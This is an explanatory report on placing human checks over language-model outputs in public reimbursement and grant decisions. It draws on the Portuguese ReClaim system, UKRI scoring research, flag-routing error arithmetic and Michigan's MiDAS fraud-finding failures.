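# Human oversight of language models in public funding decisions: where the human check should sit

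## How funding decisions are made and what language models do in them

Human oversight of language models in public funding means that officials and outside experts check the output of a large language model (LLM) before a public agency pays out or refuses money. An LLM is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can process a document and respond to instructions about it. Agencies now use LLMs to compare invoices with forms, screen out weak grant applications, and draft summaries and scores that reviewers used to write themselves. Nearly all of these agencies keep a person in charge of the decision. How much that person can catch depends on where in the process they check the output and what material they can see.

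The process differs a good deal between reimbursement claims and grant applications, the two main kinds of request. In a reimbursement claim, the applicant asks a public body to repay money already spent and provides invoices and other documents as support. A grant application is a request for money for future work.

### A claim, from invoice to payment

A homeowner in Portugal who wants the state to cover part of the cost of new windows must follow the rules in the call that Fundo Ambiental (2023), the country's environmental fund, issued for its home-energy programme. The homeowner can claim only after the windows are installed and the installer has been paid in full. They submit the claim through the fund's website with the invoice and receipt, a property record no more than six months old, proof of the bank account, and photographs of the house before and after the work.

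The fund numbers the claims in order of arrival because the budget can run out. Its assessors then decide whether each claim is eligible. They may use only the data and documents in the file and a check of the homeowner's tax and social security status. If something is missing or inconsistent, they can ask for clarification once, and the homeowner has ten working days to reply.

A formula determines the amount of support. In a worked example from Fundo Ambiental's *Orientações Técnicas e Gerais* (2024), its guidance for applicants, windows cost €3,000 before value-added tax. The programme covers 85% of that (€2,550) but caps support for windows at €2,000, or €2,200 for homes outside the Lisbon and Porto districts. A homeowner in Coimbra therefore gets €2,200.

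If a claim is eligible, the homeowner signs an acceptance form, and the fund checks the invoices and proof of payment, then pays by bank transfer. The fund returns ineligible claims and explains why. The homeowner can then correct the file and resubmit it as a new claim, at the back of the queue, or contest the decision within ten working days without adding documents. Auditors can review a paid claim later, and the homeowner may have to repay the money if the rules were broken.

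### A grant, from proposal to ranked list

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the umbrella body for the United Kingdom's seven research councils. Its *How we make decisions* describes the usual route for applications in which researchers choose their own topic. Outside experts first review the application against published criteria, typically without comparing it with other applications. The applicant replies to their comments, and a panel then agrees a score based on the application, the reviews and the reply.

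The score places the application in one of three tiers. UKRI funds the top tier first and does not fund the bottom tier. It uses what is left of the budget to fund some applications from the middle tier, and may choose among them partly at random or by strategic priority. Where tiers are impractical, UKRI ranks all the applications and funds them in order until the budget runs out.

At the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), the panel's ranked list is formally a recommendation to the council. UKRI's *How AHRC panels work* says that a moderating panel should settle the final grade using the reviews and the applicant's reply, without reassessing the application. *After submission*, the University of Leeds' guide for its own applicants, says that the funding cut-off depends on the budget, not the panel, and that the funder can attach conditions to its offer. People near the end of the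 process therefore rely heavily on what others wrote earlier, and a mistake in an early review or score can carry through to later stages.

A funding decision can also be hard to undo. UKRI treats its decisions as final. Applicants usually receive the reviewers' comments, but under the standard process described in UKRI's *Grant funding*, the councils will not discuss the scores or ask the experts to clarify them. The Portuguese homeowner, by contrast, has a second chance to get an error noticed.

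### Right answers and reasonable disagreement

An item is whatever unit a reviewer checks, whether one field of a claim, one score, one statement in a draft or a whole application. Most items in a claim have a right answer. For example, the tax number on the invoice either matches the one on the form or does not. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), who built an LLM system for checking the Portuguese claims, describe that checking as "highly deterministic" in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*. One exception is the call's rule against excessive expenses, because two assessors could disagree about what is excessive.

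*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses expert scores for 2,267 applications to two UKRI councils. Outside reviewers score each application from 1 to 6. The rank correlation between two reviewers' scores is 1 if they put the applications in the same order and 0 if their orderings are unrelated. The average between reviewers was 0.24. Between panel members, who give a preliminary score from 0 to 10 before they meet, it was 0.38. The higher figure is difficult to interpret because panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments first, which should bring their own scores closer together, but they also score only the applications that passed an earlier cut, and good applications are harder to tell apart.

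Some of this disagreement is about values, so more careful reading would not remove it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two competing proposals. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a small language but has no dataset or partner yet. The other wants to study an English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels keep favoring readiness, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. The panel cannot learn from either application how much readiness should count.

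A funder also cannot simply wait and see which projects succeed. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a sound idea can fail for reasons outside the researcher's control, such as unexpected side effects from a vaccine.

An agency can measure a model's accuracy on claims by going back to the documents and counting its mistakes. For grant scores, it can only measure how closely the model agrees with experts, who agree only weakly with each other. Many questions in grant work do have right answers, though, such as whether the applicant is eligible or whether a figure in a summary appears in the application.

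### Why agencies want the help

The Portuguese programme received around 80,000 claims with an average of eleven documents each, or about 880,000 in all. Marques and colleagues report more than 80 checklist items per claim, which comes to over six million. Under the call, decisions were due within 60 working days of the start of assessment, which was set for January 2024. A year later, the consumer organisation DECO Proteste reported in a headline that half of the applications remained unpaid, in an article that Marques and colleagues cite.

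Research funders are also receiving many more applications. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, up from 4,807 the year before. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) gives a projected success rate of about 4.8%, down from 8.8%. AI cannot account for all of this rise, because the ERC also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after the PhD to 0–10 years. That change does not explain the growth in applications for Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers. Those rose from 2,534 in 2024 to 3,458 in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). At the European Innovation Council, which backs new technology, proposals to one scheme rose from 257 in 2023 to 611 in 2025. SwissCore's *Impact of the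 use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that the council's president sees AI as a possible contributor to such increases. Funders also want to decide faster, and UKRI has set itself a target for this.

Applicants do write with LLMs. The most-quoted European figure comes from *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli, 2026), which covers every application by a firm to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. By the end of 2024, around 40% of the proposal abstracts showed some LLM-modified content. The figure covers only firms' abstracts, and it does not mean that a model wrote 40% of the text. Use was more common among younger and less innovative firms and in countries with weaker English. Proposals that relied heavily on LLM text scored lower, but a comparison of repeated submissions of the same proposal found no sign that using an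 LLM had caused the lower scores. On this evidence, LLMs mainly make it easier to apply.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large US universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with the public record of awards. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from 2021, then used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to estimate the share of LLM-modified sentences in later abstracts. That share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed steeply. Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, one with almost no modified sentences and one with around 10 to 15%. A detector based on GPT-3.5's word frequencies may well miss text from newer models, so the upward trend is more reliable than the estimated percentages.

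Qian and colleagues also found that abstracts with more LLM text were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. At NIH, proposals with heavier LLM use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded, even among proposals from the same investigator. At NSF they found no such link. The journal version, published in August 2026, drew on 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). All this probably means that reviewers have more proposals to read and can infer less about an applicant from fluent writing than they once could.

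### Four jobs for a language model

Agencies and researchers have given LLMs four jobs in this process.

| Job | Example of input | Example of output |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and matching data | An invoice and the homeowner's form | Two different amounts, €1,254 and €1,323, with the label "Manual Check" |
| Screening | A research proposal | A mark that the proposal is unlikely to succeed |
| Summarising | An application of more than 50 pages from a company that sells sunglasses | Five paragraphs on its products, markets and plans, including expansion into Ireland, Canada and Brazil |
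| Scoring | Two sections of a research proposal and the funder's criteria | A score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 |

During extraction, the model turns a scan or photograph into separate fields, such as buyer, date and amount. The system then compares each field with the form. The Portuguese system labels a match "No Verification Needed" and gives a mismatch the label shown in the table.

Screening, or triage, removes some applications before experts assess them. The Spanish funder la Caixa uses LLMs to identify proposals with little chance of funding, and people then quickly review those in case the model was wrong, as Thelwall and colleagues describe. In one UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, however, AI removed half of the applications before a person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

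The sunglasses summary comes from a second Portuguese system, for companies that want to sell abroad. Marques and colleagues did not let the model freely draft the separate paragraph on the company's revenue before and after the project. The system derives that paragraph by rule from the financial sheets, because a wrong number there would do real damage. To score proposals, Thelwall and colleagues asked the model the same question several times in slightly different words and averaged the scores. The average can be a fraction, such as 4.2 from four scores of 4 and one of 5, which helps to separate proposals that would otherwise tie.

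### What the person in the loop does

Agencies usually describe their safeguard as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person stands between the model's output and the decision. For Marques and colleagues' systems, this means that outputs "serve strictly as recommendations". This definition establishes who is responsible but doesn't specify what that person looks at. Items that the system sends to a person are flagged, and all others are unflagged. The label "No Verification Needed" is meant to let the reviewer skip a field, so a reviewer can be in charge of a claim and never look at most of its fields.

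The model can make two kinds of mistake on an item. A missed error is a fault that the model passes as correct. If nobody catches it, the agency pays the wrong amount or pays someone who does not qualify. A false alert is a correct item that the model marks as faulty, which wastes the reviewer's time. Marques and colleagues call the missed error a false positive and the false alert a false negative, which can confuse readers who treat an alert as the positive result.

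Whether a reviewer catches a model's error depends on how the reviewer works. Approving means accepting or rejecting the model's output without checking the evidence behind it. Verifying means comparing the output with the source documents, or reaching one's own judgement before seeing the output.

Suppose a homeowner's invoice for windows lists €1,000 for the work, €230 in VAT and a total of €1,230. The programme does not refund VAT, and Fundo Ambiental tells applicants to enter amounts without it, but the homeowner enters €1,230 on the form. The model wrongly extracts the invoice total as the eligible amount. The reviewer's screen shows €1,230 from both the form and the invoice, with the comment "amounts match".

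An approver reads the comment and confirms it. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so even an attentive approver would miss the error, and the fund pays €1,045.50 at the 85% rate. A verifier opens the invoice, sees the VAT line and corrects the amount to €1,000, so the fund pays €850.

A verifier can open the invoice and still not check the eligible amount properly. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. A verifier who has just read "amounts match" may glance at the total at the foot of the page, see €1,230 and close the file. It is safer to read the eligible amount off the invoice before looking at the model's figure.

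To verify a model's grant score, a reviewer has to read the proposal and settle on a score before seeing the model's, because there is no record, such as an invoice, to check it against. This takes about as long as reviewing the proposal without a model.

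## Choosing the point at which a person checks

An agency gets little of the speed it wanted from the model if its reviewers verify every item, so it has to choose where they check. There are seven main positions, and each leaves some errors that even a careful reviewer cannot catch.

| Where a person checks | What they can still stop | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs, on its inputs | A missing page, the wrong document, a badly chosen instruction | Every mistake the model then makes |
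| In parallel with the model, blind | Any mistake that the person and the model do not share | Mistakes that both make, for instance because the file is misleading |
| After the model, on every item | Any mistake that conflicts with the evidence, if the reviewer opens it | Mistakes that look right on the screen, if the reviewer goes no further |
| After the model, on flagged items | Mistakes among the flagged items | Every mistake in an unflagged item |
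| On refusals only | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments |
| At the final panel | Contradictions and weak reasoning in the cases that arrive | Applications removed earlier, and facts that a summary left out |
| On appeal | Wrongful refusals that the applicant notices and contests in time | Everything that nobody contests, and harm already done |

The model accepted the claim from the homeowner who entered €1,230 instead of €1,000. A clerk who checks the upload before the model runs finds a legible invoice and sends it on. Someone who reads the invoice independently writes down €1,000, and the disagreement exposes the error. A reviewer who sees every item can catch it by opening the invoice. Checks at the other four positions miss it. A reviewer of flagged claims never sees this one because the amounts matched, and a reviewer of refusals never sees it because the fund is paying. An official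 who signs off a list of payments sees only a total. The homeowner has no reason to appeal, having received €195.50 too much.

If a model wrongly marks a good research proposal as weak, the final panel will never see it, but a person who checks the refusals could catch the mistake.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tried a check on inputs with Colorado's unemployment insurance office. One language model suggested topics to follow up in a disputed claim, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics and could add instructions. A second model then drafted questions for the worker and the employer, which the adjudicator edited. This lets the adjudicator drop an irrelevant topic before the second model writes anything about it. It does not help when both the first model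 and the adjudicator miss a topic.

Blind parallel review lets the fewest model errors through, but it requires a person to repeat the whole job. Agencies can find even ordinary double-checking hard to sustain. At the EU's Research Executive Agency, two authorised people normally verify independently that an organisation applying for money is what it says it is. Between 2021 and 2022, the number of organisations to validate rose from 4,554 to 10,670, and the number of more complicated ownership checks rose from 46 to 1,091. According to Technopolis Group's evaluation of the agency (2026), it temporarily cut back the second check on standard, lower-risk cases, a decision it made in advance and documented.

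Running the model twice is a poor substitute for a second person, because agreement between runs of one model is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight different set-ups. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of those, about one in five. The human coders were not always right, since some questions cover several topics. Models from different developers might also share fewer mistakes.

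Canada's immigration department, IRCC, leaves refusals to its officers. Its tool for visitor records approves the eligibility of the most routine applications and sends the rest to officers, who approve most of those too. The tool never recommends a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that an officer also does the security checks, makes the final decision in every case and can overturn the tool's approval. *AllotNet* (2026) applies the same principle in a model for allocating humanitarian aid. The system can put people in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

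However, making a claim wait can amount to refusing it if the money runs out. If a model held back certain Portuguese claims for review, some homeowners could miss out on funding even though no one had refused their claims.

### A rule for placing the check

A person should check every model output after which a case could otherwise end or money could move without further review.

In a system like the Portuguese one, the list includes the label "No Verification Needed" on an amount, because a payment can follow. It does not include "Manual Check", because a person checks the amount next. For grants, it includes the mark that removed half the applications in UKRI's cybersecurity call before anyone read them.

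*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one. An agency can tell which it has by looking at what happens to a file after the model produces its output. If an output of "reject" closes the file, the model has determined the outcome, even if officials call the output a recommendation.

Deadlines are easy to leave off the list. Suppose a model writes to a homeowner about a missing document, and the claim lapses if the homeowner doesn't reply within ten working days. The model's letter can then end the case even though the model never produced a refusal. Before the claim lapses, someone at the agency should check whether the document was really missing and whether the letter went to the right address.

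A further check must also be able to change the result, so the person needs the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to decide differently. A panel that receives only a model's summary does not have the evidence. AHRC's moderating panels, for example, do not reassess the application, so an error in a summary could easily pass through such a panel.

Agencies bring in an expert early for some decisions. Staff at Ireland's Health Research Board decide whether applications are eligible, but if they think a proposal falls outside the scope of the call, they ask the review panel's external chair for input and endorsement, according to HRB (2026). Deciding whether a proposal is in scope takes more judgement than spotting a missing signature, and a proposal ruled out of scope never reaches the panel.

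The rule can produce a very long list of cases to check. With over six million checklist items, the Portuguese programme could not have a person check every match that might lead to a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests varying the check with the stakes. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Under this scheme, routine approvals get only the overall review, which can cover many cases but reveals harm to individuals late. A person approves each decision that exceeds a certain sum or involves a vulnerable applicant.

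That seems sensible, but there is little direct evidence on which arrangement works best. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm that supports child protection decisions, lists two questions for future research: which decision points are best, and how to divide cases between algorithms, people and the two together.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments

The applicant, who is harmed by a wrongful refusal, is usually the first to notice it, provided the notice arrives and gives a reason they can check. A homeowner in Coimbra who is wrongly refused €2,200 has already paid the installer, and the budget may be spent by the time they contest the decision or resubmit. A researcher whose proposal a model removes may learn only that it was unsuccessful, and the team may have moved on before the next call for proposals.

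The only person outside the agency who could notice a wrongful payment is the one who gains from it. The cost falls on the budget and, once that runs out, on people further back in the queue, who would not know why they got nothing. A thousand overpayments of €195.50 would come to €195,500, enough to pay 88 homeowners the €2,200 maximum.

An agency can in principle reverse a wrongful payment by asking for the money back. For a business with a small overpayment, this probably makes a wrongful payment the milder error. But a household may have spent the money in good faith, and trying to recover it on the basis of another automated finding can do more damage than the original mistake.

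For claims, it makes sense for a person to check every refusal but only some payments, with more attention to large sums. Some refusals will still be wrong after review. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food assistance refusals in the United States are wrong.

In competitive grants, approvals and rejections are harder to separate, because the budget is fixed and each award takes money from another applicant. If a model's inflated score lifts a weak proposal above the cut-off, a better one drops below it. A funder that reviewed only the rejected proposals might look at the better one, find its score fair and never discover why it lost.

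### How many errors remain

How much a check achieves depends on three quantities. The error rate, e, is the share of items for which the model's output is wrong. The routing share, r, is the share of those errors that are in items a person reviews. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors in the reviewed items that the reviewer catches.

The items that are both wrong and in front of a person make up er of the total. Reviewers catch erd. Subtracting the errors they catch from the errors the model made gives:

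residual error rate = e − erd = e(1 − rd)

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and do not spoil correct outputs by overruling them.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 items and the model is wrong on 400 of them, so e is 4%. These numbers, and those below, are invented. In option A, a reviewer approves every item, spending two minutes on each and catching 30% of the errors. In option B, the reviewer verifies only the 25% of items that are flagged, spending eight minutes on each and catching 80% of the errors among them. The flagged items contain 90% of all the errors. Option C is the same as option B, except that the flagged items contain only 30% of all the errors.

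| Option | Items reviewed | Minutes per item | Hours | r | d | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approve everything | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 1 | 0.3 | 120 | 280 |
| B: verify flagged items, good flags | 2,500 | 8 | 333 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 288 | 112 |
| C: verify flagged items, poor flags | 2,500 | 8 | 333 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 96 | 304 |

All three options take the same time. Option B leaves fewer than half as many errors as option A, and option C leaves the most. Checking fewer items leaves fewer errors only if enough of the errors are in the flagged items. Here the two approaches catch the same share of errors when r is 0.375, because 0.375 × 0.8 equals the approver's 0.3. A random quarter of the items would contain about 25% of the errors, so flags only slightly better than chance are not good enough.

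Verifying all 10,000 items at the same detection rate would leave 80 errors but take 1,333 hours. Option B gets most of that benefit in a quarter of the time. This partly answers an objection in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing to argue that agencies can achieve the promised automation only to the extent that they relax human oversight. Option B does relax oversight, since nobody checks 7,500 of the items, but those items contain only 40 of the 400 errors, compared with 280 in option C.

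The share of outputs sent to a person can change without anyone noticing. Yorke tested a hypothetical rule that flagged any output with a confidence score below 0.99. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 69.6% overall and 83.6% among the unflagged outputs, so about 65% of the errors were among the flagged ones. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, overall accuracy was almost the same, at 68.5%, but the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and those contained less than 2% of the errors.

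An error here means a disagreement with the human coders. The collapse may be partly technical, because the recorded score could come from a point in the text before the final answer. Even so, agency staff could change a prompt, see that the model was about as accurate as before, and not realise that they had lost nearly all of their human check.

Flags can also target the wrong kind of error. If a system flags a field only when the form and the invoice appear to differ, a person sees all its false alerts but none of the errors it misses. For missed errors, r is then zero, so even a perfect reviewer of flagged fields would correct none of them. An agency should therefore calculate the residual rate separately for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. It can estimate r by sampling unflagged items and d by planting known errors in the queue.

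### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, an automated system that used fixed rules to look for fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's decision in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to people whose claims for benefits did not fit their employers' wage records. If they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system classed the case as fraud. It did the same if they picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to mislead anyone.

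MiDAS then sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system issued a demand for payment, and if people did not pay, the state could intercept their tax refunds and take money from their wages. All of this could happen without a person looking at the case.

Under the placement rule, a person should have checked each fraud finding before the notice went out. CSG, a consultancy working for the state, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But under CSG's design, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree.

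Agency staff made some of the fraud findings themselves, but they used the same rules as the software and also treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Checking whether the rules had been applied correctly would not have revealed that the rules were bad.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of these findings found 93% were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results. Staff reviewed 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. The reversals totalled almost 44,000, according to WMUK's *State Unemployment Fraud Review Vindicates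 Almost 44,000* (2017). The difference between the two rates may not be due to the investigators, because the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had no way of assessing intent. Magesh and colleagues estimate that the state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, while Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number at about 40,000. The agency's figures count cases, and some people had more than one case.

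The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but that could not undo all the harm. Carr describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had vehicles repossessed or went bankrupt, and who were still failing credit checks years later. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years. Many others were excluded because the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

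### Relying on appeals

Michigan had an appeals process throughout, and an agency has good reasons to want one. Appeals take up staff time only when someone objects. The person appealing knows their own circumstances and can supply facts missing from the file, as the Michigan agency pointed out. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of the cases they heard, a figure that includes cases unrelated to fraud.

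An appeal can also come before the harm. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw), a federal appeals court noted in 2023 that the last four plaintiffs in one of the MiDAS lawsuits all had several levels of appeal open to them and lost money only months or years after the fraud finding. The court ruled for two agency supervisors because no clearly established law forbade what they had done. It did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

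Few people appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 of the Michigan fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Nobody contested roughly 44,000 wrong findings, so even if every appealed finding had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of all wrong findings. In the formula, r was therefore at most about 0.1.

Many people did not know about the finding until the 30 days had passed. One woman's notices went to her old address. The state took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016, and she says she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. She accepted that she should have updated her address. But someone who no longer receives benefits has little reason to watch for letters about them, and an agency that relies on appeals has to allow for that. It also cannot treat a low number of appeals as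 a sign that its refusals are correct.

Research funders restrict appeals further. The Australian Research Council considers complaints about administrative process but not about assessors' ratings, according to its *Appeals against NCGP administrative processes*. HRB does not accept disagreement with reviewers' comments as a ground for appeal. The Research Council of Norway likewise excludes complaints about academic and expert assessments, according to its *Complaints about decisions*. An applicant could therefore probably appeal if a model misread a date and ruled them ineligible, but probably not if it gave an original idea a low score and a reviewer adopted that score.

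HRB gives applicants three working days to query an ineligibility or shortlisting decision informally, and completes the whole appeal within 20. This schedule lets an applicant whose appeal succeeds rejoin the competition before it ends, but it leaves little time to work out what went wrong. In Technopolis Group's survey on the EU agency, 30% of unsuccessful applicants who had used the appeal procedure said that it was unclear or hard to find.

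Appeals do more good when an agency also corrects the same error for people who did not appeal. In 2021 the Australian council ruled applications from 32 physics researchers invalid because they cited preprints, which are papers not yet published in a journal. Its appeals committee upheld the 28 appeals it received and extended the ruling to the four researchers who had not appealed, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian researchers win appeals over preprints ban*. Six of the 32 had ranked highly enough for funding and received it. An agency that discovers a model's error through an appeal can likewise search for the same error in other cases, including those nobody appealed.

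## Checking reimbursement claims

ReClaim, a system developed by Marques and colleagues for Portuguese home-energy claims, flags fields where the form and the documents differ, and reviewers mainly check those fields. The developers tested its output on 200 claims and measured how much faster reviewers worked with it. Their figures suggest a real gain in speed but give little information about errors in the fields that reviewers skip.

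### From uploaded files to a label

The system turns the homeowner's form into structured data and links each uploaded document to its claim. GPT-4o then reads the documents. A typical prompt lists the values to find, such as a tax number or the address of an installation, with an instruction to return "None" for any that are missing. Later steps compare those values with the form and the programme's rules, for example checking whether one date falls after another.

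The reviewer gets a report in three parts. The first covers eligibility, including the type of property and the dates of the invoices. The second covers details common to all claims, such as names, tax numbers and invoice numbers. The third covers technical details that depend on the work, such as the number and power of solar panels.

Suppose a homeowner has an invoice for €1,254 and enters that amount on the form. GPT-4o extracts the same amount from the invoice, and the system labels the field "No Verification Needed", so the reviewer can move on without opening the invoice.

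The second homeowner enters €1,323 by mistake, which produces the mismatch in Marques and colleagues' example. The system labels the field "Manual Check", and the reviewer opens the invoice and sees the lower amount. At the 85% rate for windows, the correction saves the fund €58.65. The system would have shown the same label if the invoice had been for €1,323 and GPT-4o had misread it. The reviewer would then have spent a minute or two on a false alert.

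The first claim could still be wrong, for example if the €1,254 includes VAT. A comparison can only catch inconsistencies, so it may miss a convincing forgery or a mistake that the homeowner repeats everywhere.

GPT-4o did not process about 10% of the documents, or roughly 88,000, because the system handled only common file types such as PDF, PNG and ZIP. The system flagged each skipped document to the reviewer as containing unsupported data and needing a manual check. This is a sensible way to fail, because the reviewer knows that the model has not processed the document.

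Running the model cost an average of €0.09 and took 90 seconds per claim. The system processed all 80,000 claims in less than three weeks, for a total of about €7,200.

### What the test measured

The 200 test claims produced about 7,000 fields. The developers sorted the system's outputs into five groups.

| Output | Share of fields | What it means for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88% | The output is right, though a correct alert still needs attention |
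| Minor error | 5% | The reviewer can spot the mistake at once, such as a misspelt name |
| Reading error | 4% | The model could not read or process the file properly |
| False alert | 3% | The reviewer checks a field that was right |
| Missed error | 0%, after rounding | The reviewer gets no warning |

The line between some of these groups is unclear because Marques and colleagues list false alerts as an example of a minor error and also count them separately. The true share of false alerts could therefore be above 3%. One of their made-up sample reports shows what a false alert might look like. The homeowner's form and the official registration both list a solar inverter's power as 3 kW, and the invoice does not mention it. Yet the reviewer sees a comment that the form matches neither document.

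The developers also report that reviewers could skip manual validation for about 76% of field checks (84% in the eligibility part of the report and 67% in the technical part). They counted a field as not needing a person if the output was correct, or if it was wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. This differs from the share of fields that the system labelled "No Verification Needed".

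Someone had to know the right answers to sort the fields like this. A reviewer working on a live claim sees only the label and the extracted values, and cannot tell from them which outputs are correct. The reviewer will also miss a misplaced digit unless they look at it.

The 76% is also hard to reconcile with the table. Correct outputs and minor errors together make up 93% of fields, and under the developers' definition reviewers could have skipped all of them. The difference may be correct alerts. When the system correctly flags a mismatch between €1,323 and €1,254, a person still has to deal with it. Marques and colleagues do not report the share of fields that the system left unflagged, which an agency would need to know how much its reviewers no longer see.

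### How many errors the system missed

The 0% for missed errors is the most important result in the table, and it is encouraging. A plausible reason for it is that the sample prompt gives GPT-4o images of the document but not the amount the homeowner declared. If the model misreads an invoice, the wrong number will rarely match the form by chance, so most misreadings should produce false alerts. A system that showed the model the declared amount and asked whether the invoice supported it would lose some of this protection.

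But 0% here means anything below 0.5%, or up to about 35 of the 7,000 fields. It is also a share of all fields, most of which presumably had no errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 350 fields contained an error and the system missed 30 of them. The missed errors would be 0.43% of all fields, which rounds to 0%, but almost 9% of the errors. If each missed error were in a different claim, 30 of the 200 claims, or 15%, would contain one.

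The published results do not rule this out, because Marques and colleagues do not report how many fields contained a real fault. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the routing share for missed errors or reliably calculate the residual error rate.

They also do not say who marked the fields, or whether the markers read the documents before seeing the system's output. If the markers saw the output first, automation bias could have led them to miss the same errors as the model.

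The developers spread the 200 test claims evenly across types of work. If that means 40 claims for each of the five types, thermal insulation and water efficiency made up 80 of the test claims. In the real programme they made up less than 2%, while heating and cooling systems accounted for almost half. (The published shares add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.) An even spread is a good way to find out whether the system fails on a rare type of claim. But to estimate accuracy across the whole programme, the developers would have needed to weight the results by how common each type was, which could raise or lower the overall figure.

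The test covered about 35 fields per claim, while the reviewers' checklist has more than 80 items. One field may cover several items, or the system may leave some items to the reviewer.

The developers' priorities are another reason to want a more precise figure. After talking to the evaluation teams, they concentrated on reducing false alerts, which create extra work for reviewers. This made sense for a programme with a large backlog, but it can increase missed errors. For example, a system that accepts small differences between two addresses will raise fewer alerts about abbreviations, but it may also accept number 18 in place of 18B.

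They didn't test this trade-off when they chose a model. They picked GPT-4o over Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro after reviewers compared summaries of ten applications from the separate programme for companies, and GPT-4o won 21 of the 30 votes. That is some evidence that GPT-4o writes better Portuguese summaries, but the comparison didn't measure how often either model would pass a faulty invoice. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably read poor scans better, but it would still need a specific VAT check to catch the error in the first homeowner's claim.

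### Why reviewers were only a fifth faster

Marques and colleagues report that reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1% after the system was introduced, and that the programme saved more than two months overall. The gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect if reviewers could skip three-quarters of the field checks.

The simplest explanation is that reviewers spend most of their time on work other than field checks. Suppose a claim used to take 60 minutes. A 20.1% rise in productivity would cut that to about 50. If skipping 76% of the field checks saved those ten minutes, and every check took equally long, then all the field checks together used to take about 13 minutes. The other 47 minutes went on work that the system did not affect, so even a perfect model that removed every field check would only cut the total to 47 minutes.

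Marques and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks still required significant manual work. Reviewers sent homeowners an average of more than two requests for clarification per claim, and they still had to reach a decision.

The checks that reviewers can skip are probably the quick ones. Comparing two names takes a few seconds, but working out why an invoice lists a different solar panel from the technical documents can take much longer. Once a reviewer has opened an invoice to check one flagged field, skipping the other fields saves little time.

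Unsupported files would have had a similar effect. With eleven documents per claim and 10% of documents in an unsupported format, a person had to read about one document per claim from scratch, on average. If these documents were spread at random, about 69% of claims would have had at least one. They were probably concentrated in fewer claims, because someone who uploads one file in an unusual format is likely to upload others.

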